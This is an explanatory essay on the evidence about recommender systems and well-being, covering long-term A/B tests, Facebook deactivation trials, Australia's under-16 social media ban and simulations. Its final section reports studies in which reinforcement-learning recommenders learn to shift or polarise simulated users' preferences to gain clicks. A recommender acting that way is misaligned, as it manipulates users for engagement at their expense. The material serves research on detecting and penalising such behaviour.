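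Habit is harder to rule out, because someone who stayed up late for a week may simply have kept doing so. Luo and colleagues argue that habit would repeat old viewing patterns without changing the mix of videos. But this ranker takes the time of day into account, and it may well show more games and less news at 2 a.m. than at breakfast. The published shares are daily averages, so more viewing at night could shift them even if the ranker learned nothing new about users.

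If that were the full explanation, the shift towards games should have shrunk as late-night use declined, but it did not. It therefore seems likely that the ranker learned something, but the data don't show how much of the lasting increase that learning caused.

A better test would give the boost to some people and not others, and let the ranker learn from only half of each group. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) shows that recommendations can be held fixed during a test. It reports a two-week experiment on 852,937 Spotify users. Some got personalised podcast recommendations, and the rest got the ten podcasts most popular among users of the same gender, age group and country. Personalisation raised podcast streams by 28.9%. Spotify chose both sets of recommendations beforehand and did not update them, so the ranker's learning during the test can't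 have contributed to the increase.

The sleep experiment also risked interference between the groups, because the ranker learned from both groups' data. Luo and colleagues expect the interference was small, since only 10% of users were in the treatment group and personalised rankings depend mostly on a user's own history. They argue that any interference would have made the groups more alike, so the true effect is, if anything, larger than the one they found. That is plausible here, but they did not measure the interference.

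Training a separate ranker for each group would stop the leakage. But as Brennan and colleagues point out, a ranker with less data performs worse, and a 10% group would have had far less data than the other 90%. One remedy is to compare two equally small groups and leave everyone else out of the analysis.

### How Google measured what users learn

Google had worked on a simpler version of this problem years earlier. Its engineers wanted to know whether people who see poor ads in search results gradually learn to ignore ads, which they called ads blindness. Suppose that Google shows 10% more ads and people at first click on each ad as often as before, so total clicks rise by 10%. If people later become 12% less likely to click on any given ad, total clicks fall to about 97% of the original level (1.10 × 0.88 ≈ 0.97). A test that ended before people changed their behaviour would show only the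 initial gain.

Running the test for longer does not fully solve this, because the immediate effect of the change also varies with the season and other updates. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes two solutions. In the simpler one, called a post-period, Google shows both groups the same ads after months of treating them differently. Any remaining difference in how they click must come from what they experienced before.

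A post-period can measure how users have changed only after the treatment ends, so Google added a second comparison. Each day, it gave the new system for one day to a fresh random set of users who had nearly always had the old one, and compared them with users who had been on the new system all along. Both groups saw the same system that day, so the difference between them showed how much the long-term group had changed.

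Across ten changes to Google's ads, people's willingness to click changed quickly at first and then levelled off. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) attributes this to the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked. Google used the findings to halve the number of ads on its mobile search pages over two years, and reports that this benefited both users and the business.

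The eight weeks after the sleep campaign were in effect a post-period, since the platform had gone back to treating everyone by the same rules. But those rules could now produce different feeds, because the ranker had different data about people who had responded to a reminder. A lasting difference could therefore come from the users, the ranker or both. To isolate the users' part, the platform would have had to rank some people's feeds without any data from the campaign. A test that tracks only users' behaviour can't separate the two causes, and a test that ends with the intervention can't detect lasting effects from either.

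### Long tests since 2015

Companies have run more long tests since then but have published few of them in detail. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Tests at these platforms typically last between three days and three months. At least seven platforms have tested a single feature for three months or more.

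The experts mostly agreed that an effect seldom changes direction over time. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. The exceptions often involve the quality of what people see:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Higher than in the control group after a year |
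| YouTube demoted "trashy" videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Higher than in the holdout after three months |
| Facebook removed some quality checks from ranking | Views of posts up about 0.4% after a month | Activity lower after two years |

Reversals may be more common than this record suggests. Companies usually stop tests that are going badly, so few harmful changes run long enough for anyone to see how their effects develop. Sigerson and colleagues say systematic public evidence is scarce. A ranker also changes during a long test as it learns from new data, which they list as an unsolved problem. Simulations in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) suggest a similar risk, because recommendations that seemed to broaden people's choices when measured at one moment narrowed them over time.

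*Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) describes a direct test of exploration, a three-month experiment that deliberately showed people new and little-known videos on a short-video platform with billions of users. The team divided the videos as well as the users, so that discoveries made in one group did not reach the other. The team concluded that exploration improved users' experience in the long run. The sleep campaign may have done the same thing by accident, although its stated purpose was to get people to watch less.

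Simionato (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects*, tries to avoid the wait by combining several cohorts of users in a short test and fitting a curve to predict where the effect will settle. This prediction can't account for later changes in the ranker that don't show up in the short test.

The longest published test concerns advertisements. Facebook has kept ads out of the feeds of a random group of users for years, and Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues used this group for a nine-year experiment in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (2025). They offered people money to leave Facebook for a time, to measure how much they valued it. Among 53,083 users, those with and without ads valued Facebook about equally. Collis says in slides on the study that the researchers "stumbled upon" the group, which Facebook kept to measure the combined effect of many product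 changes.

A company could also survey such a group about sleep or mood, but it would need many people. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports from an earlier industry workshop that changes to ranking seldom affect well-being or polarisation enough for a typical test to detect.

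## Taking a platform away: campus roll-outs, paid deactivation and Australia's ban

If ordinary changes to a ranker are too small to show up in people's well-being, researchers can study the much bigger change of gaining or losing the whole platform. Economists have compared colleges before and after Facebook arrived, and have paid people to leave it. Since December 2025, Australia has been trying to remove a whole age group from social media at once.

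### Facebook arrives on campus

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and to the general public in September 2006. In between, it admitted colleges in batches. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, matched the dates to a long-running survey of student health and used a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change at colleges that had just got Facebook) − (change over the same period at colleges still waiting)

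Comparing each college with its own past removes lasting differences between colleges, such as those between Harvard and a community college. The subtraction then removes the effect of anything that was happening to students everywhere. The rest is Facebook's effect, provided that the two sets of colleges would otherwise have followed the same trend. That assumption could be wrong because Facebook chose the order and started with highly selective universities. Braghieri and colleagues found no sign that the colleges were diverging before Facebook arrived, but the colleges could still have diverged later for some other reason.

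Facebook's arrival at colleges worsened an index of students' mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations, and more students said that poor mental health had affected their academic work. The study compared colleges with and without access to Facebook, so its estimates include students who never signed up. The Times of Israel's *Facebook directly linked to decline in mental health, new study says* reports increases of 7% in depression and 20% in anxiety, but wrongly limits them to students who had an account.

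When Facebook reached a college, most of a student's friends could join at about the same time, so the estimate of its effect includes much of how users affected one another and the students who stayed off. This makes it closer to a population-level effect than anything an ordinary A/B test measures, at least for a population the size of a college.

Braghieri and colleagues think the cause was unfavourable social comparison, in which students saw their classmates' lives online and felt worse about their own. The effects were larger for students who might expect to compare poorly with their classmates, such as those who lived off campus or did not belong to a fraternity or sorority.

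Engagement ranking can't have caused the harm. The blog post *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) points out that the Facebook of those years had profiles and friends but no content feed and no general photo sharing. Facebook didn't launch its News Feed until September 2006. The study is evidence that a social network can harm its users without a ranker, but it can't show whether adding one made things better or worse.

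### Paying people to leave

A randomised experiment avoids the worry about trends. Before the 2018 US midterm elections, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues asked 2,743 Facebook users how much money they would want for deactivating their accounts for four weeks (*The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, 2020). The 1,661 who would accept $102 or less entered the trial. The researchers paid a random subset to deactivate and checked that they had done so.

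People who left Facebook spent less time online, including on other social media, and more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They felt slightly better and knew less about the news. Their views on policy became less polarised, but affective polarisation did not change significantly. After the experiment, they used Facebook over a fifth less than the control group.

Two years later, *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Mason, 2024) reported a far larger trial, which was part of the research project that tested chronological feeds. It recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. The researchers paid a random 27% to stay off it for the six weeks before the presidential election, and the rest to stay off for only one week. Everyone in both groups had therefore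 agreed to leave for money.

| Deactivating Facebook | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| People in the trial | 1,661 | 19,857 |
| Weeks off (treatment, control) | 4, 0 | 6, 1 |
| Well-being or emotional state | +0.09 SD | +0.06 SD |
| News knowledge | −0.19 SD | not significant |
| Index of political polarisation | −0.16 SD | not significant |

The 2020 figure for emotional state comes from a working paper that Allcott and a larger team released in 2025. It combines answers about happiness, depression and anxiety. Leaving Instagram improved the same index by 0.041 SD. Exploratory analysis suggested that the Facebook effect came mainly from people over 35 and the Instagram effect from women under 25. (Meta has run deactivation research of its own, which comes up in the section on the court cases.)

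The fall in polarisation did not reappear in the larger 2020 trial. Its estimates for both affective and issue polarisation were precise and close to zero, for Instagram as well as Facebook. Perhaps people follow a presidential election through so many other channels that leaving one platform makes little difference. Even so, the 2018 result is now weak support for the idea that Facebook polarises its users. Leaving either platform in 2020 reduced political participation, mainly online.

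The improvement in mood has held up better, since it appeared in both years, but it is small. Participants knew which group they were in, so some may have reported feeling better because they expected to. Both trials also took place just before an election, when a break from Facebook may be more of a relief than usual. The first trial left out the 39% of users who wanted more than $102 to deactivate, and they may be the ones who get the most from the platform.

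### Leaving alone and leaving together

In 2018, people wanted an average of $180 to give up Facebook for a month, which Allcott told the American Economic Association "demonstrates just how much value Facebook adds to people's lives". After a month away, they valued it $14 to $18 less. But even the lower amount is what people wanted for leaving alone and missing the invitations and jokes their friends still share there. If their friends left too, they would presumably make plans some other way.

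A deactivation trial can therefore understate how much people would gain if everyone left, as in the invented example in the first section. It can also overstate the gain, because a person who quits Facebook may still hear the news from friends who read it there, and those friends would know less if they had quit too.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tried to measure the difference by asking American college students about TikTok and Instagram. They first asked how much a student would need to be paid to deactivate an account for four weeks while other students kept theirs. They then asked whether the student would want to be paid, or would pay, for a deactivation that covered the participating students at the university, including the person answering. The choices could have real consequences, so students had a reason to answer honestly.

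The first two rows of the table give the average answers, and the third is calculated from them. V(me, others) is what a month is worth to a student, with 1 for using the platform and 0 for not using it. The first question measures V(1,1) − V(0,1), and the second measures V(0,0) − V(1,1). Adding them gives V(0,0) − V(0,1), the harm that other people's use does to someone who stays off.

| Average per student for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
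|---|---|---|
| Payment wanted to leave alone | $59 | $47 |
| Would pay for everyone to leave | $28 | $10 |
| Implied harm to a non-user from others' use | $87 | $57 |

By the usual economic measure, TikTok gives each student $59 of value a month, the amount it would take to pay the student to give it up. By a second measure, which also counts the harm to non-users, the average student is $28 worse off because TikTok exists. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a trap, because each student has good reason to stay while everyone else does. They found that fear of missing out was an important part of the trap. The version published in 2025 also finds that welfare is positive by the first measure and negative by the second.

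The second answer is harder to trust than the first. Most people have taken a break from an app and know roughly what it is like, but hardly any student has spent a month at a university where nobody used TikTok. Real stakes gave students a reason to answer honestly, but most still had to guess what that month would be like. Students who disapprove of social media may also have used the question to say so, since they risked little by doing it. And people usually ask for more money to give something up than they would pay to get it, so the sums in the third row are only rough.

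The students were also asked only about a month without one platform, during which they could keep the others, so their answers don't show whether they would like to live without social media. A student might happily give up TikTok if everyone moved to Instagram. College students are also unusual because their friends mostly live nearby. Someone whose friends are scattered, or who has found a community online, might pay a good deal to keep the platform running.

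The gap between the two answers is wide, even if the exact amounts are wrong. This is good evidence that people may be willing to pay for an account, or keep using it, without being glad the platform exists.

### Australia removes accounts, but not many teenagers

A ban could in theory get everyone out of such a trap at the same time. Australia's law, which took effect on 10 December 2025, requires ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from holding accounts. Messaging services and online games are exempt. Companies can be fined, but children and parents can't.

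In June 2026, the government said that platforms had removed more than 5 million accounts and that it would double the maximum fine to A$99 million because too many children were still on social media (AdNews' *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban* (2026)). The protocol for the official evaluation, *Evaluation of the Social Media Minimum Age on Australian Young People*, had estimated that about 1.2 million young people would lose accounts. That would be about four removed accounts per person, so the number of removals is a poor guide to how many people left. In December 2026, TikTok became the first company fined under the ban, for allegedly hindering an investigation into whether it was enforcing the rules (The Queenslander's *TikTok first to be fined under social media age ban* (2026)).

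Surveys give a better idea of what happened. The regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, is running the official evaluation with Stanford University's Social Media Lab. Before the ban began, it surveyed 4,121 children aged 10 to 16 and one parent of each. It plans to follow them for two years, using further surveys, interviews, smartphone tracking and administrative records. The evaluation covers outcomes such as sleep, self-esteem, psychological distress, family conflict and exposure to harm online. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) gives results for the 803 children aged 10 to 15 who answered a shorter survey in March and April.

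At about the same time, *Why Bans Fail* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 507 Australians aged 14 to 18. *Assessing early effects of Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) followed 408 adolescents from before the ban until three months after it. *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (Xinhua, 2026) reports the results of a July survey of 136 teenagers.

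| Survey | Ages | Measure | Comparison | After the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eSafety | 10–15 | Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% before | 42.1% |
| eSafety | 10–15 | Used one in the past four weeks | 85.9% before | 81.5% |
| Bursztyn and colleagues | 14–15 | Used one in the past week | 87.1% of those aged 16–18 | 63.8% |
| Barnes and colleagues | Under 16 | Still used restricted platforms | none | Over 85% |
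| July survey | 14–15 | Had kept or created an account | none | 77% |

The figures differ partly because many children use platforms without an account, or through someone else's, but they all show that most teenagers who used social media before the ban still do. Few had to try very hard to keep using it. Half of the children who kept an account told eSafety that the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and another 18% said it had estimated their age wrongly.

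Mental health and well-being had not changed by the three-month survey. When asked how the ban had affected them, 65.4% of children said it had had no impact, 19.9% said the impact was negative and 11.5% said it was positive. eSafety fairly warns that it is too early to judge the policy, but waiting won't help much if children stay on the platforms.

If losing an account helped a child as much as leaving Facebook helped American adults in 2018 (a gain of 0.09 SD), the average across all children would rise by about 0.009 SD, because the share with an account fell by 10.3 percentage points. A simple comparison would need more than 180,000 children in each group to have a good chance of detecting a change that small. So the survey could easily have missed real benefits or harms to the children who lost their accounts.

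### Why few teenagers complied

Bursztyn and colleagues estimate that about 27% of 14- and 15-year-olds who would otherwise have used the platforms had stopped (1 − 63.8 ÷ 87.1). These teenagers are in much the same position as students who quit TikTok alone. They reported less pressure to check their phones and more good time with family and friends, but they were more bored and found it harder to keep up with their friends.

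A second survey asked teenagers what share of their peers would have to comply with the ban before they would do so themselves. Banned teenagers said 68% on average, but thought that only about 30% were complying at the time. A teenager with a 68% threshold would not comply at that level, and as others give up, those still complying have less reason to continue. From the stated thresholds, Bursztyn and colleagues calculate that compliance would settle at about 15%. Teenagers also saw those who complied as less popular, which makes it harder for compliers to start a trend.

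The prediction depends on teenagers knowing how they would react to a situation they have not been in. Use was indeed much more common among those who thought most of their close friends were still on the platforms (80.9%, compared with 36.5% of the rest), but people also choose friends who are like themselves. Bursztyn runs a company that develops digital wellness tools, and Duckworth holds shares in it. According to the paper, the company had no role in the research.

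eSafety found one sign of movement in the other direction. The share of children who agreed that "most kids my age use social media" fell from 85.1% to 74.0%, and fewer thought that those without it were missing out. If that continued, and platforms began to check ages properly, more teenagers might find it bearable to leave. So far their beliefs have changed more than their behaviour.

### Looking for a control group

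Even a ban that worked would be hard to evaluate, because it started for every Australian under 16 on the same day. Researchers therefore have to compare these children with people the ban doesn't cover, or with the same children before it started.

eSafety's results already show what can go wrong with a before-and-after comparison. Children reported doing more homework after the ban, but the first survey had run into the summer holidays and the second took place during term. Children also get older between surveys, and older teenagers use social media more. In the study by Barnes and colleagues, daily use fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose among those over 16, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). If the younger group would otherwise have followed the older one, the ban reduced their use by more than the before-and-after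 figures suggest.

Older teenagers are not an ideal comparison either. In the survey by Bursztyn and colleagues, 81% of 16-year-olds and 91% of 18-year-olds used the platforms. Using only 16-year-olds as the benchmark lowers the estimate of compliance from 27% to about 21%, while using American 14- and 15-year-olds, 97.5% of whom used the platforms, raises it to 35%. And if the ban did keep 15-year-olds off the platforms, it would also affect their 16-year-old friends, who would no longer be an untreated group.

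eSafety also plans to compare children who lost their accounts with those who kept them. Those groups differ in more than their accounts, since a child who lets an account go may have stricter parents or less interest in social media to begin with. An independent four-wave study at the University of New South Wales, described in Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking mental health and cognitive changes*, will add measurements of depression, anxiety and cognition, but it has the same national ban to work with.

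Other countries may provide a better test. Britain, France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Türkiye have moved towards similar laws. If these laws take effect at different times and are properly enforced, researchers could compare countries the way Braghieri and colleagues compared colleges.

### The dispute over adolescents

Australia acted before researchers had agreed there was a problem for the ban to solve. The best-known case for harm is *The Anxious Generation* (2024), in which the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt blames smartphones and social media for much of the rise in adolescent depression and anxiety since the early 2010s. Haidt argues that the damage is partly collective, because when other children grow up online, life changes even for a child who has no phone.

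Sceptics point out that the link between social media use and mental health is weak. Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026) note in *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* that reviews of reviews have found only small associations, though they accept that social comparison and inappropriate content may harm young adolescents. Even a small association could arise because unhappy teenagers spend more time online. Lim, Cheng and Lim (2026) conclude in *Adolescent Mental Health in the Age of Social Media* that the evidence doesn't support a simple model in which more screen time means more harm. They think the risk depends more on how vulnerable the adolescent is and on what the platform shows.

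Studies that follow the same children for years can at least show whether social media use or poor mental health came first. One Australian project has surveyed about 1,200 children every year since 2012, and the Royal Children's Hospital's *Why Early Adolescence Matters* uses its results to argue for particular attention to the early teens. Gilbert (2026), in *Delaying children’s first use of social media may protect mental health*, describes research that supports the same conclusion. But parents who delay a child's first account probably differ from other parents in ways that also affect mental health, and no such study can fully adjust for those differences.

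Haidt's collective argument is serious because comparing heavy and light users misses any harm that falls on both. It also makes the theory harder to refute, since a weak correlation no longer counts against it. The campus study is the best available check because it would have detected harm to everyone at a college. Its estimate of 0.085 SD is almost the same as the 0.09 SD that individuals gained by leaving Facebook on their own in 2018. This gives no sign of a collective harm many times larger than the individual one, but the comparison is loose because Facebook had changed so much between the two studies.

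The campus study covered college students, and the deactivation trials covered adults. A small average harm to young adults seems likely on this evidence. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on children, and the effect on a 12-year-old could be larger, smaller or quite different.

Supporters of the ban can point to evidence other than average mood. A study for the Australian government found that about 70% of the 10- to 15-year-olds who used social media had seen harmful content and about 14% had experienced grooming behaviour, according to the editorial *Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* (2026). Opponents can reply that teenagers lose things they value. In *What can we learn from Australia’s social media ban for teens?* (Nowak, 2026), Jeff Hancock, who directs the Stanford lab working on the evaluation, says teenagers use these apps to keep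 up with their teams, run small businesses and stay in touch with grandparents.

### The ranker and the rest of the platform

Someone who deactivates Facebook loses the ranked feed along with photographs, groups, messages from acquaintances, advertisements and notifications, and gains perhaps an hour a day. Any of these could explain a change in mood. The campus study shows that comparison with classmates can do harm without a ranker. A ranker might make such comparisons worse by promoting the most admired photographs, or reduce them by showing funny videos instead.

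Separating the ranker's effect from that of the platform as a whole would take a trial with three groups, one with the ranked feed, one with a chronological feed and one off the platform. The difference between the first two groups would be the ranker's share. In 2020, Facebook and the academics tested the chronological feed and deactivation in separate experiments, with participants recruited differently for each. Neither change detectably affected polarisation, so there was no measured effect to divide.

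For well-being, the nearest comparison is the 2023 experiment on X, in which switching the ranker off made no significant difference. This does not show that the benefit of leaving Facebook comes from the rest of the platform rather than the ranker, because X is a different service and the experiment was too small to detect an effect of 0.06 SD reliably. A simple comparison would need about 4,400 people in each group to do so, and the X experiment had about 1,900.

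Australia's ban separates them even less well, because it applies to accounts and a recommender can work without one. The share of children with a YouTube account fell from 33.2% to 23.3%, the largest drop for any platform, but eSafety found no significant fall in the share who used YouTube. Many children who no longer have accounts presumably still watch what YouTube recommends, either logged out, when the recommender has less data about them, or on a parent's account, where it treats them as the parent.

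## Do recommenders learn to change their users? Simulations and the evidence from YouTube

A ranker can do harm without foresight, for example by promoting posts that start arguments because people reply to them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell goes further in the 2019 book *Human Compatible*, arguing that the best way for an algorithm to maximise clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to show people what they already like. On this account, people with extreme political views are easier to predict, so the algorithm pushes people towards extremes. Russell counts the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

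### Reasons for doubt

A sufficiently capable system could plausibly learn to change what its users want, but there are reasons to doubt that any existing feed does. Changing what somebody wants is hard, and it may gain few extra clicks compared with matching their existing tastes more closely. Some apparent changes in preference are also changes in what people know about. If YouTube shows a keen gardener a channel they had never heard of, they may click on its videos for years without any change in what they want.

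The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah reviewed the most widely read arguments that recommenders are addictive or polarising and found them unconvincing. Many of the supposed problems seem to predate recommenders, and when companies change their products after an outcry, this may show only that they responded to public pressure. Shah does not claim that recommenders are harmless, but treats a plausible story about incentives as a reason to look for data rather than as evidence of harm.

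*Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, by Vendrov and Nixon, had listed political radicalisation among the side effects of the big recommenders. In response to Shah's criticism, they added a note in October 2021 accepting that the evidence for such harms was "quite weak and speculative". In the comments, people also disagreed about whether recommenders plan at all. One view was that most systems trained by reinforcement learning (RL) just repeat what worked before. The other was that they can carry out new sequences of actions towards a goal, and that a small but growing share of recommenders used RL.

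Russell's claim depends on the recommender optimising for more than the next click. A system that scores only the next click has no incentive to give up a click now in order to change the user in a way that brings more clicks later.

### When changing the user pays

An RL system does have such a reason. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, set out the decision problem that these recommenders typically face. It has five parts:

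- the state, which is what the system has recorded about the user, such as clicks on each kind of article in the past hour and the past day
- the action, which is the item or set of items it shows
- the transition function, which gives the probability of each possible next state after an action
- the reward, a number based on something like clicks or likes
- the discount factor γ, which sets how much later rewards count

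The system tries to maximise R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, where Rₜ is the reward at step t. A myopic recommender has γ = 0, so it tries to maximise only R₀. The horizon is the number of steps the system takes into account.

Suppose a user clicks on item N with probability 0.6 every time it appears. Item S starts at 0.5, but the user's interest grows by 0.1 with each showing, up to 0.9. The table gives the expected total clicks if the system shows the same item every time.

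| Number of showings | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item N | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Item S | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 3.5 |

A myopic system shows N because 0.6 is higher than 0.5. It makes the same choice every time, so the user's interest in S never grows. A system that plans over five steps shows S, which gets 3.5 clicks instead of 3.0. With these numbers, planning favours S at any horizon of four steps or more. If the sequence never ends, it favours S when the discount factor γ is above about 0.52.

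The reward doesn't measure whether the change is good for the user. The clicks would be the same whether S was a language course or a conspiracy channel. They would also be the same if the user had simply discovered something they were always going to like.

A myopic system can also change people, as a side effect. If S started at 0.61 instead of 0.5, the myopic system would show it for the immediate click, and the user's interest would climb to 0.9, just as it does with the planning system. Evidence that a recommender shifts people's tastes therefore doesn't establish that it has learned to do so for later reward.

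A system rewarded for clicks also gains nothing from predictability alone, since a user who never clicks is perfectly predictable. Russell's argument works only if extreme users click more, not just more predictably.

### Preference shifts in simulation

Russell later helped produce the most developed simulation of the problem, presented in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022). The team wanted a company to be able to predict how a new recommender would change its users, and judge whether the change was acceptable, before switching it on.

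To predict the change, they trained a model on 7,500 simulated histories, each ten steps long. The model's only inputs were the items the recommender offered and the ones the user chose, both of which a real platform would record. From these it estimated the user's next preferences. To test a new recommender, they let it choose the next set of items, used the model to predict the user's choice, added that choice to the history and repeated the process.

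Judging the change is harder, because people's tastes change anyway and often for the better. Carroll and colleagues do not try to define a good change. They name a few changes that they are willing to call "safe" and measure how far a recommender departs from them. Write xₜ for the item the user chooses at step t, uₜ for the user's preferences at that point, and vₜ for the preferences the user would have had after a safe shift. A user's engagement with an item is the product of the item and the preferences, which is large when they match. The distance from the safe shift is

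D = Σₜ E[xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·vₜ]

where E is the average over possible outcomes. D is large when people are engaging with things that they would not have cared for if their tastes had developed safely.

The team used two versions of vₜ. The first is the user's initial preferences, so any change counts as suspect. The second is the preferences the user would develop with a recommender that chose items at random. The team calls the changes that occur under this random recommender natural preference shifts.

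The next table compares three recommenders: a myopic one, one trained by RL to maximise engagement over time, and one trained by RL with a reward that also included the two safe-shift scores. The last two rows are calculated from the published figures above them.

| | Myopic | RL | RL with safe-shift scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement, by the user's current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
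| Value of the same items by initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Value of the same items by natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Published total of the three scores | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |
| D from initial preferences | 3.72 | 7.57 | −0.93 |
| D from natural preferences | 3.70 | 8.58 | 0.71 |

The RL recommender got the most engagement and moved users towards a single region of the space of possible tastes. Judged by their original tastes, the items they ended up choosing had slightly negative value. The RL recommender's total score was 35% worse than the myopic recommender's. The total includes engagement, where RL did best, so it understates how much further the RL recommender moved users. Measured by D, it moved them at least twice as far.

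The myopic recommender shifted people in the same direction, but less. Its total was 40% below that of the RL recommender with the safe-shift scores.

Including the safe-shift scores also cut engagement by about 30% compared with ordinary RL, leaving it below even the myopic system's. The paper describes this as a slight loss, but a company that makes its money from engagement would probably disagree.

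Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which an RL system would act on its incentive to manipulate. Simulated users whose tastes fell in either of two regions chose less randomly, which made them easier to engage. The result shows how a system that plans ahead behaves when it has such an opportunity, but it doesn't measure how often such opportunities exist.

The prediction model was also least accurate for the manipulative recommender, where errors would matter most. This was an ordinary RL recommender trained on the model's simulated choices. Its estimated total score was 7.17, but its true score was 3.36. For the version trained with the safe-shift scores, the estimate was 15.15 and the true score was 15.52. The estimates still ranked the two correctly, but they made the manipulative recommender look much safer than it was. A real company could not check these estimates, because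 it has no access to its users' true preferences.

The idea of a natural shift also has problems. Nobody's tastes develop by watching a random sample of everything on YouTube. And a recommender that helped someone discover chess could score poorly, because the method treats every change outside its short list of safe ones as suspect. Carroll and colleagues accept this drawback for the sake of caution.

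### Polarising users for little gain

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a more openly political case. Their recommender makes 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 0.4 chance of clicking on the left-wing source and a 0.1 chance for each of the others. Kasirzadeh and Evans assume that articles from the opposing side make partisans more likely to click on their own side's source, up to a probability of 0.75.

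The trained recommender used much the same strategy with both left-wing users. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed centrist and left-wing articles to identify the type of user. It then showed mostly right-wing articles, which the user rarely clicked on but which made the user more partisan. In the second half, it showed left-wing articles, which the user clicked on. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and showed the centrist, whom it could not polarise, mostly the kind of articles they already liked.

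The recommender did this without representing anyone's opinions. It recorded only how many articles from each source it had shown and how many the user had clicked on. Those counts were enough for it to learn that a run of right-wing articles often came before a run of left-wing ones that got many clicks.

Kasirzadeh and Evans found that this strategy collected about as much reward as a crude alternative, which showed random articles for the first third of the session and then stuck to the source with the best record. They find it worrying that training kept arriving at the manipulative strategy when a safer one was about as good. The result also suggests that a company might be able to rule out this kind of manipulation without losing much reward, at least in a world like the simulated one.

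The backfire assumption probably doesn't hold for most people. It draws on research in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation. But when Facebook showed people fewer like-minded posts and more from the other side in 2020, their attitudes did not detectably change. If opposing articles have little effect on most readers, the middle phase of the strategy would only lose clicks.

### Why a myopic recommender may not be enough

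Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) show in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that rewarding the recommender only for the next response, an obvious remedy if planning is the problem, can fail.

In one test by Krueger and colleagues, a learner repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating loses the learner half a point now and gains it a whole point at the next step. A myopic learner, which considers only the immediate reward, should never cooperate, and ordinary ones almost never did. The researchers then trained many myopic learners side by side and, at regular intervals, replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. Under this selection, the learners often cooperated. Those that had recently cooperated were receiving the extra points when scores were compared, so more of them survived, even though no individual learner was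 looking ahead.

The team also simulated a simple news site. Showing an article about a topic raises a user's interest in that topic, and users become more or less loyal to the site depending on how well the top article suits them. The recommender's score is its accuracy in predicting clicks. Selection among recommenders improved accuracy faster, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. The mix of users changed faster too, and after a few hundred steps usually only one type was left, which partly explains why clicks had become easier to predict.

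Some of this drift would happen without selection, because the team built it into the environment. Selection increased it only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. The team tried to remove the incentive by moving the learners between separate copies of the environment, so that none would benefit from its own earlier actions. That worked in the simple tests but not on the news site.

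Companies carry out a similar selection when they test many rankers and keep the one that retains the most users. Each ranker may be optimised only for the next click, while the choice between them depends on weeks of user behaviour. Krueger and colleagues did not study that process, but their results are a reason not to assume that a myopic ranker keeps a company's system from learning to change its users.

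### Different assumptions about people

Later models add more realistic behaviour on both sides of the screen. In Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, an opinion is a number between −1 and 1, and users can decide not to click. If x₀ is a user's original opinion, xₖ₋₁ the latest one and u the position of the recommended item, then clicking on it moves the user to

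xₖ = αx₀ + βxₖ₋₁ + (1 − α − β)u

where α and β measure the pull of the original and latest opinions. Take α = 0.3 and β = 0.2, and suppose that someone who is completely against a policy (−1) keeps clicking on articles completely in favour of it (+1). Their opinion settles at (−0.3 + 0.5) ÷ 0.8 = 0.25, which is mild support. If they stop clicking, it drifts back to −1.

Users in this model can therefore protect themselves by clicking less when they notice their views have moved too far. A second paper, Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, adds a social network. Clicking less still helps, but only partly, because friends who keep clicking pass on some of the recommender's influence.

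*Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (Davidson and Ye, 2025) simulates an endless video feed whose ranker learns from likes, dislikes and watch time. In the simulations, populations that started out neutral were the easiest to polarise, while those that were already polarised did not become more so. Mixing in viral videos, which the ranker promotes to everyone because they are popular, could reduce polarisation.

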